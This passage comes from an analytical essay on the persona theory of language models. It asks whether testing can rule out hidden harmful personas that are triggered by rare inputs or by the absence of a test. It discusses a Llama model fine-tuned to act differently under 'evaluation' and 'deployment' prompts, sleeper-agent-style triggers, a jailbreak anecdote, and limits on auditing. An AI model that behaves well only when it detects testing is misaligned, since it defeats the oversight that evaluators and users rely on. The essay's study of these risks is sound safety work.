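1. The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
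2. The candidate hypotheses include systems whose behaviour depends on signs of testing.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the tested conversations and diverge on some of the others.

No test within that set of conversations can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the system's replies. The message probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, and the reply probabilities are the same by assumption, so each transcript, and each possible set of results, has the same probability under both. Repeating the tests any number of times can't help, because every run has the same distribution under both hypotheses.

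Assumption 3 already contains nearly all of the conclusion, since a tester obviously can't distinguish two hypotheses that agree on everything the tester can see. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this, calling the theorem "illustrative" and noting that the existence of such hypotheses follows directly from finite testing. The proof doesn't need assumption 2. A persona that does harm whenever someone mentions a particular village in Norway satisfies assumption 3 if no test mentions the village, even if the persona has no concept of a test.

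Sensitivity to testing is a different problem because it limits what a larger test can do. A tester who keeps adding topics will eventually get to Norwegian villages. But if the system reacts to some feature that all the tests share, adding topics will never reach the conversations where it behaves harmfully. The same question could even get a good answer in the test and a harmful one in real use.

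The theorem also contains no probabilities. For any finite set of tests, you can describe a persona that passes all of them and does harm elsewhere, just as you can describe a coin that lands heads a thousand times and tails every time after that. Whether to worry about such a persona depends on its prior probability.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the idea with a simulated grid in which an agent has to get past deadly lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route in the test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the two failed at almost the same rate, 0.009% and 0.008%. In real use, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. The second agent was programmed to behave this way, so the results illustrate the theorem but don't add evidence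 that real systems are like this.

In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to output one harmless label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. On new questions with the original system prompts, the model chose the right label every time. With reworded system prompts, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. All but one of the valid labels it gave were the evaluation label, whichever situation the prompt described. So a small model can learn to behave differently in tests, as assumption 2 requires, but this one seems to have learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of a test.

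### Hidden types in economics

Economists have a longer history of studying hidden types that imitate one another. In a game devised by Reinhard Selten, a chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The rival in the second-to-last town can work this out, so it isn't deterred either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town.

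Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a little uncertainty about the chain's payoffs. The chain might be "tough", meaning it fights every rival. A "weak" chain then has a reason to fight early rivals, because later ones may mistake it for a tough one.

In an example with two towns, a price war costs the weak chain 1, and scaring off the second rival is worth 2 to it. The second rival stays away if it thinks the chain is more likely than not to be tough. If the rivals start out 60% sure that the chain is tough, a weak chain will always fight in the first town. The likelihood ratio of a fight is then one, so the rivals remain 60% sure and the second one stays away.

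If the rivals start out only 20% sure that the chain is tough, a weak chain doesn't benefit from perfect imitation, because a fight would leave them at 20% and the second rival would enter anyway. The weak chain's best policy is to fight a quarter of the time. A fight then raises the probability that the chain is tough to one half, which leaves the second rival indifferent between entering and staying out. So a type that imitates for gain produces a likelihood ratio of one only when it gains more from perfect imitation than it loses.

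Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) reached a more hopeful result in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. They studied a long-lived player facing a series of short-lived opponents, who see its actions only through a noisy public signal. They showed that the player cannot permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that it would have no reason to stick to if everyone knew its type.

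A restaurant is a rough analogy. Once customers trust it enough to blame a bad meal on bad luck, it can save money by cheating now and then, but the bad meals still add up as evidence against it. If honest cooking produces a bad meal 5% of the time and cheating raises this to 5.5%, customers who pool their records need about 18,000 meals to reach 100 to 1 against honesty, assuming evidence accumulates at its average rate.

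The imitation in these games can also occur in language models, and a persona doesn't need a strategy for it. One commenter on Nardo's post described how a model's good behaviour might depend on some internal quantity that was positive throughout training. Training would then never correct what the model does when the quantity is negative. The commenter had seen something similar in a simple agent trained to balance a pole, which became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value. Another commenter replied that incompetence isn't the opposite of competence, and that a competent villain would be a different matter. That is a fair objection to using the pole as an example of a hidden harmful persona, but neither failure could be predicted from behaviour in training.

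Cripps and colleagues' result that false reputations fade applies less well here, because it requires the player to cheat where the signal can detect it. A persona that always recognises a test has no reason to do harm in one, so its test record stays clean however many tests it is given. Its harmful acts affect the signal only in real use. The result is therefore somewhat encouraging for people who monitor deployed systems, even with unreliable monitors, but not for people who rely on tests the persona can recognise.

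Their opponents also know how each type would play, an advantage testers lack because nobody has such a description of the hidden persona in a chatbot. The result is also about the long run. Eighteen thousand meals is soon enough to catch a restaurant that skimps on butter, but some harms are so serious that a persona has to be caught before it causes them even once.

### Doubts about the list of personas

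All of this assumes a list of personas with a probability for each, but a predictor can be split into personas in more than one way, as the two-letter case showed. Nardo called this the "preferred basis problem", after a similar problem in quantum mechanics, and wrote that it makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

In the three-persona case, we can merge the well-behaved persona and the triggered one into a single persona that behaves well until the trigger appears and then does harm with probability 2/7. The merged persona has a prior of 70%, and the unreliable persona has the other 30%. Together, these two personas give every text the same probability as the original three did. But after a thousand clean acts, the merged persona's probability is almost 100%, so it now counts as identified, even though the chance of harm on the trigger is 28.6%, the same as with the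 original three.

At the other extreme, you can define a separate persona for every possible text, which makes the theory true of any predictor. So a claim such as "the persona is now almost certainly known" has little content by itself. But a claim about what the system will do if the trigger appears does not depend on how you divide the system into personas.

A related objection in the comments is that training adjusts one overall distribution rather than choosing from a set of ready-made personas. This is less serious for an outside observer, whose hypotheses can be about whole systems. A system that does harm when the trigger appears differs from one that doesn't, even if nobody ever finds the trigger.

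The list could also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues leave open how exhaustive the persona selection model is, meaning whether the chatbot's behavior could ever surprise someone who fully understood the Assistant.

Their clearest example of a surprise involves two honest personas. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. Developers train a model to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it could write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the chatbot would mislead its users without either persona lying, because Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice is never asked.

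A story can have the same effect if the Assistant is a sincere character whom the plot later corrupts, or an unwitting sleeper agent whom some event will activate. Studying the Assistant's character would then reveal no harmful plan, because the plan is part of the plot.

Any such mechanism that behaves well under observation also has a likelihood ratio of one against the well-behaved persona. If we give it a prior of 5% and scale down the other three priors to make room, its probability rises to 7% after a thousand clean acts.

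Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that personas explain most of a chatbot's behaviour. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and the model can probably fit the training data more easily by reusing its skill at simulating people than by developing new aims. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour that involves no persona, as it did in programs that mastered chess and Go without human examples.

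There is little direct evidence about such personas. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly still continue text as pretrained ones do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a programming notebook and went on to write the file's metadata. Marks and colleagues count such behaviour against a strong version of the "shoggoth" view, in which the model has aims of its own. The behaviour is evidence against a shoggoth that would show itself whenever the chat format is missing. But a shoggoth that stays hidden there too would be about as likely to behave this way as a model without aims of its own, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is about one.

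### Telling the personas apart

If the trigger is a topic or a type of situation, testers can try more situations. If one test message in a thousand contains the trigger, about 4,600 clean answers give odds of 100 to 1 against the triggered persona. This approach is feasible for natural triggers, such as a request to move money, but not for a password. Ten words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 can form $10^{40}$ different sequences, so random testing will almost certainly never find the right one.

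If the trigger is the absence of a test, the tests have to look like real use. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound that helps here. A system can behave differently in tests and in real use only if something that it can observe differs between them. Let $R$ be the setting (test or real use, equally likely), let $Z$ be everything the system can observe, and let $V$ be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of act. Then

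$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

where $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much $Z$ reveals about $R$ (here in natural logarithms). If $Z$ amounts to a clue that points to the right setting 55% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.005, and no kind of act can be more than ten percentage points more common in real use than in tests.

Ten points is still a lot if the act is serious. To guarantee a difference of no more than a tenth of a point, the clue could be right at most 50.05% of the time. The test messages would also have to match real ones closely, because $Z$ includes the messages. This is a demanding standard, since models already adapt to signs of testing to some extent. Watching real use avoids the problem, but the harm then happens before anyone can detect it.

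Evidence from inside the network could separate two systems whose answers are identical. Santos-Grueiro suggests recording the network's internal activity along with its replies. If that activity is distributed differently in the two systems, they are no longer observationally equivalent. An auditor still has to know which difference indicates danger, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can determine this.

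Marks and colleagues are fairly optimistic because they think the model represents a deceitful Assistant much as it represents deceitful people in its training text. Auditors can use that text to learn what deceit looks like inside the network and then watch for it. This method would work well for catching the lying version of Alice, but it would probably miss the switch from Alice to Bob, because no persona in that arrangement is being deceitful. It is most reliable if personas fully explain the model's behavior, which is in doubt. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret the parts of a network that post-training has reused than the parts it has created, in which case the existing evidence makes personas look more important than they are.

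That leaves the prior. A good argument that triggered personas are rare would be worth more than any number of clean answers.

A commenter under Nardo's post had used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a chatbot's rules, to get a harmful answer from ChatGPT. When asked for more, ChatGPT went back to behaving well. Nardo asked why this had to be a well-behaved persona rather than a deceptive one. The commenter was about 90% confident that it wasn't deceptive, partly because simpler explanations deserve more weight and partly because being good takes less computation than pretending to be good. Both arguments concern the prior. The commenter also noted that almost everything ChatGPT writes fits a helpful assistant, but this is much weaker evidence because a competent deceiver would write the same things.

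Counting bits makes the appeal to simplicity more precise, as it did for the persona with flipped traits. A triggered persona is the well-behaved one plus an exception, "except when X happens". If it takes ten bits to say that there is an exception at all, then all the triggered personas together have at most about a thousandth of the well-behaved persona's weight. If it takes two bits, they could have as much as a quarter.

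Santos-Grueiro objects that simplicity offers little protection, since about 1,500 examples were enough to teach Llama its conditional behaviour. But those examples rewarded the model for behaving differently in the two settings. They show that a network can easily learn an exception someone teaches it, but not how often ordinary training produces one by accident. Estimating that frequency would take a better theory of what networks learn, or a count of how many other models turned out to have hidden triggers once people found a way to look for them. Nobody can estimate it by watching a single chatbot behave well.

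## How imperfect prediction changes the result

An exact predictor that writes its own text turns harmful with a probability no higher than its prior for the harmful persona. This result assumes that the predictor remembers every act, weighs each one correctly, has the true persona among its candidates and never makes a mistake. Language models don't fully meet any of these conditions. The commenters who defended Nardo's claim of one-way collapse mostly appealed to limited memory.

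### Forgetting

Once a model's context window is full, each new token pushes out an old one, and good behaviour recorded in the lost text no longer affects the model's predictions. A commenter under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* showed how this can matter by making two changes to the two-letter case. The predictor now uses only the last ten letters, and once $H$ has written a B, it writes B forever, because an exposed villain has no reason to keep pretending.

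With ten A's in the window, the probability of $H$ is 1 in 1,025 and the chance that the next letter is a B is 1 in 2,050, just as for an exact predictor. But if the next letter is an A, the window again holds ten A's and both numbers stay the same. The chance of a B has stopped shrinking, so the average wait for one is 2,050 letters, and the chance of seeing one within 10,000 letters is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2050}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 99.2\%$$

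The first B rules out $W$ while it remains in the window. By the time that B drops out, $H$ has filled the window with more B's. Nardo's conclusion is therefore correct in this example.

With an exact predictor, an eleventh A would have lowered the probability of $H$ from 1/1,025 to 1/2,049. Small reductions like this one balance the rare jump to certainty, but the window removes only the reductions.

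However, forgetting can't explain a chatbot that turns bad early. In about half of these conversations, a B appears within the first ten letters, before the predictor has forgotten anything, so those cases come from the prior. One commenter remembered real chatbots turning bad sooner than the size of GPT-3's context window would suggest, though another suspected that people had cherry-picked those cases.

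The collapse also depends on $H$ never going back to A. If $H$ keeps choosing between A and B at random after its first B, the predictor is certain of $H$ until ten A's in a row push the last B out of the window, which takes 2,046 letters on average. The window then stays clean for an average of 2,050 letters, until the next B. Over a long text, the window is clean about half of the time, which matches the prior of $W$.

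This match is expected. If each persona behaves the same way throughout, the mixture's own frequencies for passages of window length are a stable pattern for the forgetful predictor. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that a chain of this kind has only one such pattern, and that a single long text settles into it, if every window can be reached from every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. The random version of $H$ meets these conditions. So forgetting alone makes the predictor alternate between the personas without favouring either. The predictor favours $H$ when $H$ is harder to leave than $W$.

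### Longer windows, summaries and memory files

How much forgetting matters depends on how many acts fit in the window and how often $H$ lapses. If $K$ acts fit, $H$ lapses on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of occasions and the priors are even, the probability of $H$ cannot fall below

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^K}{1+(1-\varepsilon)^K}$$

| Acts in the window | How often $H$ lapses | Lowest probability of $H$ | Average wait for a lapse once the window is full |
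|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 2,050 acts |
| 100 | 1 in 2 | $8\times10^{-31}$ | $2.5\times10^{30}$ acts |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 3,700 acts |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 22 million acts |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.8% | 2 million acts |

A window of 100 acts makes the commenter's switch negligible. But a persona that misbehaves once in 1,000 acts still has a 27% probability after a window of 1,000 clean acts. For a long window, the persona whose misbehavior appears soonest is one that lapses about 1.3 times in as many acts as the window holds, and the average wait for that misbehavior is about 3.6 times the window's length. A longer window therefore delays the problem in proportion to its length, and the problem then comes from personas that lapse less often.

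GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens. Several current models accept a million, enough for about 2,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each. Most chats end long before that, so no evidence drops out of the window. Forgetting matters more for agents that work for days. It also matters more for models that make poor use of the middle of a long context, although this loss of evidence is milder.

Software that runs such agents rarely deletes one token at a time. More often, it has the model summarise the older text or keep notes in a file, and puts these back into the context. A line such as "5,000 tasks completed without incident" could preserve almost all of the evidence against $H$ in a few tokens, provided the model treats it as reliable. But summaries usually record what an agent did rather than how well it behaved, so thousands of good acts may go unrecorded. A serious bad act is more likely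 to be mentioned, and will then stay in the context indefinitely. Notes that keep the bad act but omit the good ones favour the harmful persona. If the notes leave out the bad act, they favour the well-behaved persona, whether or not the full history would, and a hidden harmful persona may be writing them.

The commenter's example also assumes that the predictor treats each window as the start of a text, which a trained model might not do. Suppose the model learned from documents of 1,000 letters and sees ten A's from an unknown place in one of them. $H$ produces ten A's only at the very beginning of a document, because after that it has almost certainly switched to B's, whereas $W$ produces them everywhere. The probability of $H$ is then about 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in 1,025, and the average wait for a B grows to about a million letters. This correction helps only if villains in the training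 text reveal themselves early. In a novel that reveals its villain only in the last chapter, 200 pages of good behaviour are weaker evidence that a character is good.

### Other places to get stuck

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model with a finite window has a single long-run distribution over windows, which doesn't depend on the prompt. The proof relies on the model giving every token a nonzero probability, however small. Strictly speaking, then, a language model has no absorbing states, and it would eventually leave even a window full of B's.

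"Eventually" can be a very long time. If the model writes an A 1% of the time while a B is in view, it takes about $10^{20}$ letters to get the ten A's in a row that clear a ten-letter window of B's. Zekri and colleagues also bound how fast a model approaches its long-run distribution, but the bound weakens as the window grows. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* counts about $10^{9628}$ possible windows for GPT-3, and with that many windows the bound guarantees nothing within any realistic time.

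Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw, also has a large effect. A low temperature favours whichever persona is already ahead. In a toy model with a window of three tokens, Zekri and colleagues found that the chain settled after 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 at a temperature of 1, but had not settled after a million at 0.2. In the commenter's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds against a B, so the wait for one grows from about 2,000 letters to 4.2 million.

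A model can also fall into near-traps other than harmful personas. When commenters pressed the point about memory, Nardo conceded that the switch to a waluigi isn't inevitable, because the model may first fall into something else, such as repeating one word forever. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* explains how this happens. If GPT-3 has written 5,000 zeros, its context window holds only the last 2,048. Adding another zero and dropping the oldest leaves the window unchanged, so nothing prompts the model to stop. Another commenter thought that the vast majority of such traps are endless repetition, and noted that a theory based on plot twists doesn't predict this.

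Other traps, such as repetition, make a run less likely to end in the harmful persona $H$. If a model falls into repetition once in 500 steps and into $H$ once in 2,050, only about 20% of runs end in $H$. The rest end in repetition, which leaves the chatbot useless but harmless.

A model can also forget bad acts. One commenter observed that a character who has gone from good to bad needs an unusual kind of story to become good again. Once the model has forgotten that the character was ever good, the character needs only a story in which someone bad turns good, which is more common.

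Training could make recovery even more likely. Another commenter suggested training on transcripts in which the AI assistant never really turns bad and corrects itself after small deviations. The model would learn that the usual rules of fiction don't apply to this character. ChatGPT may already have learned something similar, which would explain why it returned to good behavior after the jailbreak.

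If a model turns bad with probability $a$ at each step and recovers with probability $b$, in the long run it spends a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of its time behaving badly. If $a$ is 1 in 2,050, that fraction approaches 100% with no recovery, but is about 0.5% with a 10% chance of recovery at each step. Recovery helps a great deal if the harm is rudeness, but much less if a single bad act can do irreversible damage.

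### Evidence with the wrong weight

A predictor with perfect memory can still go wrong by giving its observations too little weight. Suppose it counts each good act as only a fraction $\lambda$ of an act. The odds in favour of $W$ still grow without limit, but more slowly:

$$\frac{P(W)}{P(H)}\times\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{\lambda n}}$$

If $H$ lapses 1% of the time, it takes 459 clean acts to reach 100-to-1 evidence against it when each act counts at full weight, and about 4,600 when each counts at one tenth of that weight.

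If the predictor is also writing the text, this delay has a cost. The probability of $H$ stays high for longer, so lapses have more chances to occur. When lapses are rare, the total of these chances grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$, and the chance of never lapsing is approximately

$$P(W)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $P(W)$ is the prior. With even priors, an exact predictor never lapses in half of all conversations. At half weight the figure is 25%, and at one tenth it is 0.1%. Underweighting good behaviour therefore strongly favours the harmful persona, even though the predictor would become certain of $W$ if it managed to avoid a lapse for long enough.

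The problem is worse if each good act counts for less than the one before. If each counts for 99% as much as the last, all of them together never count for more than 100 full acts. For the same $H$, the odds in favour of $W$ then level off at about 2.7 to 1, and the chance of a lapse never falls below about 1 in 373 per act, so a lapse is certain to happen eventually. An exact predictor's odds can also level off if $H$ might never lapse, but its chance of a lapse keeps shrinking. An observer who saw only that the probability of $W$ had levelled off at 73% could not tell these two cases apart.

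Sometimes repeated acts should count for less. In the opening example, a hundred good answers favoured $W$ by 7.5 to 1 because $H$'s lapses were independent. Suppose instead that $H$ decides at the start of each conversation whether to do harm throughout it, and chooses harm in one conversation out of fifty. A hundred good answers in one conversation then provide no more evidence than a single good answer, and raise the probability of $W$ to 80.3% instead of 96.8%. Evidence of 7.5 to 1 would require good answers in a hundred separate conversations.

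Treating correlated good acts as independent favours $W$. When a predictor writes its own text, this error is partly self-fulfilling. With even priors and every good act counted twice, the chance of never lapsing rises to about 71%. An outside observer who makes the same error only becomes overconfident. If the observer counts every observation twice, apparent evidence of 100 to 1 is really 10 to 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever seeing such apparent evidence under $H$ to one in ten instead of one in a hundred.

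Bad acts can be correlated too. In the earlier example, $W$ slips 0.1% of the time and $H$ misbehaves 1% of the time. If a single slip leads to three bad sentences and the predictor counts each one separately, the odds in favour of $H$ rise by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. It then takes about 763 good acts, instead of 254, to return the odds to their earlier value.

### When every candidate is wrong

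So far, one of the candidates has been the true source of the text. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what Bayes' rule does when none of them is. Under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of candidates, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a very general class of models that the posterior gathers near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution $P$ and a candidate $Q$, this divergence is

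$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

As in the two-letter case, $D(P\|Q)$ is the average evidence per observation for the truth $P$ over the candidate $Q$. If $P$ generates the observations, the evidence for candidate $Q_1$ over candidate $Q_2$ grows at an average rate of $D(P\|Q_2)-D(P\|Q_1)$ per observation. In the long run, the evidence therefore favors the candidate closer to $P$, even if it describes $P$ poorly.

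The closest candidate can be the harmful one even when the true persona is good. Suppose the true persona means well but makes a bad mistake in 1% of its answers. The predictor has only two candidates, a near-perfect $W$ that errs once in 10,000 answers and an $H$ that does harm in 5% of them. Each observation records only whether an answer is good or bad. The divergence from the truth is 0.036 for $W$ and 0.025 for $H$, so the evidence favours $H$.

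In 400 answers there will be about four mistakes. Each mistake is 500 times as probable under $H$ as under $W$, while each good answer favours $W$ by only about 1.05 to 1. The four mistakes therefore outweigh the 396 good answers, leaving odds of about 100 to 1 for $H$. If the predictor then starts writing the answers, it will make about five times as many mistakes as the persona it was supposed to imitate.

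Adding a candidate persona that is well-meaning but has a 1% error rate solves this. If it has a prior of 1%, and $W$ and $H$ split the rest evenly, then at the average rate it is 100 times as probable as $H$ after about 340 answers. A description of an assistant that "never makes mistakes" may therefore be less robust than a description of one that makes some mistakes and admits them. The commenter who wanted training transcripts of a self-correcting assistant was in effect proposing to add this candidate.

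Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges. This can happen with a fair coin if the only candidates are 40% heads and 60% heads, which are equally far from the truth. The evidence depends on how many more heads than tails have come up, and that difference wanders without limit in both directions, so the predictor keeps becoming nearly certain of one candidate and then of the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single point.

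A chatbot's guess about the persona also changes what it writes next. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies economic agents in a similar position. They act, observe the consequences and update by Bayes' rule, using a model of the world that may be wrong, and their actions don't always converge. In the example above, a predictor that becomes convinced of $H$ will start writing bad answers 5% of the time, and from then on its text will fit $H$ best. If the first few hundred answers had happened to contain no mistakes, it would have become convinced of $W$ and made almost no mistakes afterward.

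### Slips that become evidence

When an exact predictor draws a bad act from its mixture, the act comes from $H$ by definition, and the calculation already allows for it. Real models also produce bad text that comes from no persona. They may misread a question, make an arithmetic error, or draw an odd token that imperfect training made slightly too probable. In the transcript, these errors look like any other act of the speaker.

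If the model assigns zero probability to a slip by $W$, a single slip rules $W$ out, even if the prior of $H$ is tiny. With an average of one slip per 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one slip is 9.5% within 100 replies and 63% within 1,000. If the model instead assigns slips by $W$ a probability of 1 in 1,000, later good replies can restore the probability of $W$, usually before the next slip. Random slips favour $H$ to the extent that the model underestimates their frequency. Accidental good acts by $H$ don't favour $W$ in the same way, because a hidden harmful persona would act well anyway.

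Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, demonstrated the effect with arithmetic. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy fell somewhat by turn 100 even with a perfect history, which shows that length alone has an effect. It fell further as they inserted more errors. The inserted errors affected larger models no less, but did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

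Reasoning helped less in Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Contextual Drag*. They showed reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem and asked them to check it and then solve the problem themselves. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, seeing one incorrect solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. Many models still did worse when they were told outright that the solution was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B's answers gradually got worse when it revised them repeatedly, whereas taking a majority vote among independent answers improved accuracy.

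These experiments are about competence, and the persona account is only one way to explain them. On that account, a speaker who has got three sums wrong is probably careless, so a good predictor should expect a fourth mistake. But a model could also be copying the earlier mistakes. In a number puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that the new solutions resembled the wrong draft in structure, which looks more like copying than like a judgement about the speaker. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also found signs of copying. When seven open models answered hard multiple-choice science questions wrongly, they gave a wrong answer already in the conversation more than 75% of the time. With four options and one earlier mistake, random wrong choices would match it about a third of the time, though a tempting wrong answer would raise that figure. Sinha and colleagues' results are harder to explain by copying,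 because every turn required a new sum.

After a harmful slip, a model that copies will repeat the same harmful act, while a model that infers a harmful speaker may go on to do other kinds of harm. Training can weaken the effect of a slip in either case, but may not remove it. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to start over whenever they judged a draft wrong, and this recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

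## Experiments on how models update their persona from context

Researchers who describe in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, as implicit Bayesian inference usually rely on a 2021 proof by Xie and colleagues. The proof covers only models that have perfectly learned to predict text generated by simple random processes. Chatbots learned imperfectly from much messier text, so only experiments can show whether they update the same way.

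### Tests with coins and quiz questions

An exact predictor that writes its own text doesn't drift towards any persona on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a closely related property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and gives heads a 60% chance on the next toss. It should also give heads a 60% chance on the 100th. If it first makes up the 49 tosses in between, its prediction for the 100th should still be 60% on average, because made-up tosses contain no information about the coin.

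Falck and colleagues gave models a list of 20, 50 or 100 coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, and described them as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. They had the models continue the list 200 times in each setting and compared the first half of the continuations with the second. They also checked whether the correlation between tosses changed with the distance between them. They ran an exact Bayesian predictor through the same procedure to show how much variation to expect by chance.

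When the continuation was half as long as the list, most models passed. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for coins with a 30% and a 50% chance of a 1. Failures became more common when the continuation was twice as long as the list. At ten times the length, two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote 1s more and more often as they went on, although they had been given no new flips of the coin.

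Part of this is unsurprising, because errors build up over a long continuation. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each toss has a 63% chance of doing so within a hundred tosses. Falck and colleagues expected this, so they gave more weight to the short continuations.

In a second test, the data came from a normal distribution with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean. In the main setting, the predictions of every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted, even over short continuations. GPT-3.5's predictions were steadier but overconfident. Their variance was 0.711, whereas a Bayesian's would be above 1 because uncertainty about the mean adds to the known variance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a third test, which used records of fever and diagnosis for an invented disease.

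These two models generally did worst, and they were the only ones with instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Falck and colleagues suspect that the tuning made the problem worse, though two models are weak evidence for this. If they are right, it would matter for chatbots, which all go through instruction tuning.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is right for the hypotheses in the prompt, which were coins with a fixed bias. But a predictor that drifts towards 1 is still Bayesian if its hypotheses include coins that become more biased over time. Any predictor counts as Bayesian if you have enough freedom to choose its hypotheses, much as you can split any predictor into personas in several ways.

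No prompt limits the hypotheses about a chatbot's persona to a fixed list. A character who is kind for 200 pages and then turns cruel is an ordinary hypothesis. A predictor that allows for such characters should expect worse behaviour later in a text than now, so it would fail a test like the coin test without making a mistake.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) respond to the related objection that models change their predictions when the same examples come in a different order. They argue that this makes the predictions worse by a measurable amount but does not refute the Bayesian account outright. They also compared models with a cruder learner that predicts the frequencies it has seen. After three heads in three tosses, this learner gives heads a probability of 100%, whereas a Bayesian learner that started by treating every bias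 of the coin as equally likely gives 80%. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there were few examples. This difference matters for personas because the cruder learner would give harmful answers zero probability after a single good answer.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports no consistent evidence that models make coherent predictions in practice. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes measuring this incoherence in a model's reasoning by checking whether its initial belief predicts which way that belief will change. A Bayesian's initial belief would not predict this, because a Bayesian who expected their belief to move in a particular direction would already have adjusted it.

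Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, retested the martingale property in a setting closer to ordinary use. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. On a common-sense question, Llama's average probabilities across runs shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. As they point out, a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it. Individual runs can still move in predictable directions that cancel out in the average.

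The probabilities also settled at values that made Llama's answers less accurate. Llama scored 50% on a set of common-sense questions when Kim and colleagues took its answers from these long runs, and 78% when it answered each question once in the normal way. Adding five independently drawn answers to the prompt before a run reduced the early drift and brought the score back to 78%.

Kim and colleagues found drift at the start, while Falck and colleagues found most of it in long continuations, but the two results may be compatible. Falck's models were given at least 20 tosses before generating their own, whereas Kim's started with only the question, and giving them five ready-made answers was enough to steady them. Kim and colleagues also measured how fast the drift faded by looking only ten answers ahead, which could miss a slower drift. If personas behave like quiz answers, which is far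 from certain, a chatbot's first few replies have an outsized influence on the rest of the conversation.

### How examples of a persona add up

The fullest test on personas is in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. The five sets describe a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, someone who rejects morality, and someone who thinks life has no meaning.

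Before each test question, the prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the chatbot had supposedly answered as the persona would. The persona says yes to half of the statements and no to the rest, so a model that just repeated the most common earlier answer would do no better than chance.

With no examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the persona's answers a fairly low probability. As the examples accumulated, the probability rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off near 100%. Bigelow and colleagues describe this with a formula for the odds of the persona $c$ against everything else, $c'$, on a logarithmic scale:

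$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $N$ is the number of examples in it and $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds. The middle term is the evidence from the examples. The last term describes a change made inside the network and is zero in an ordinary conversation.

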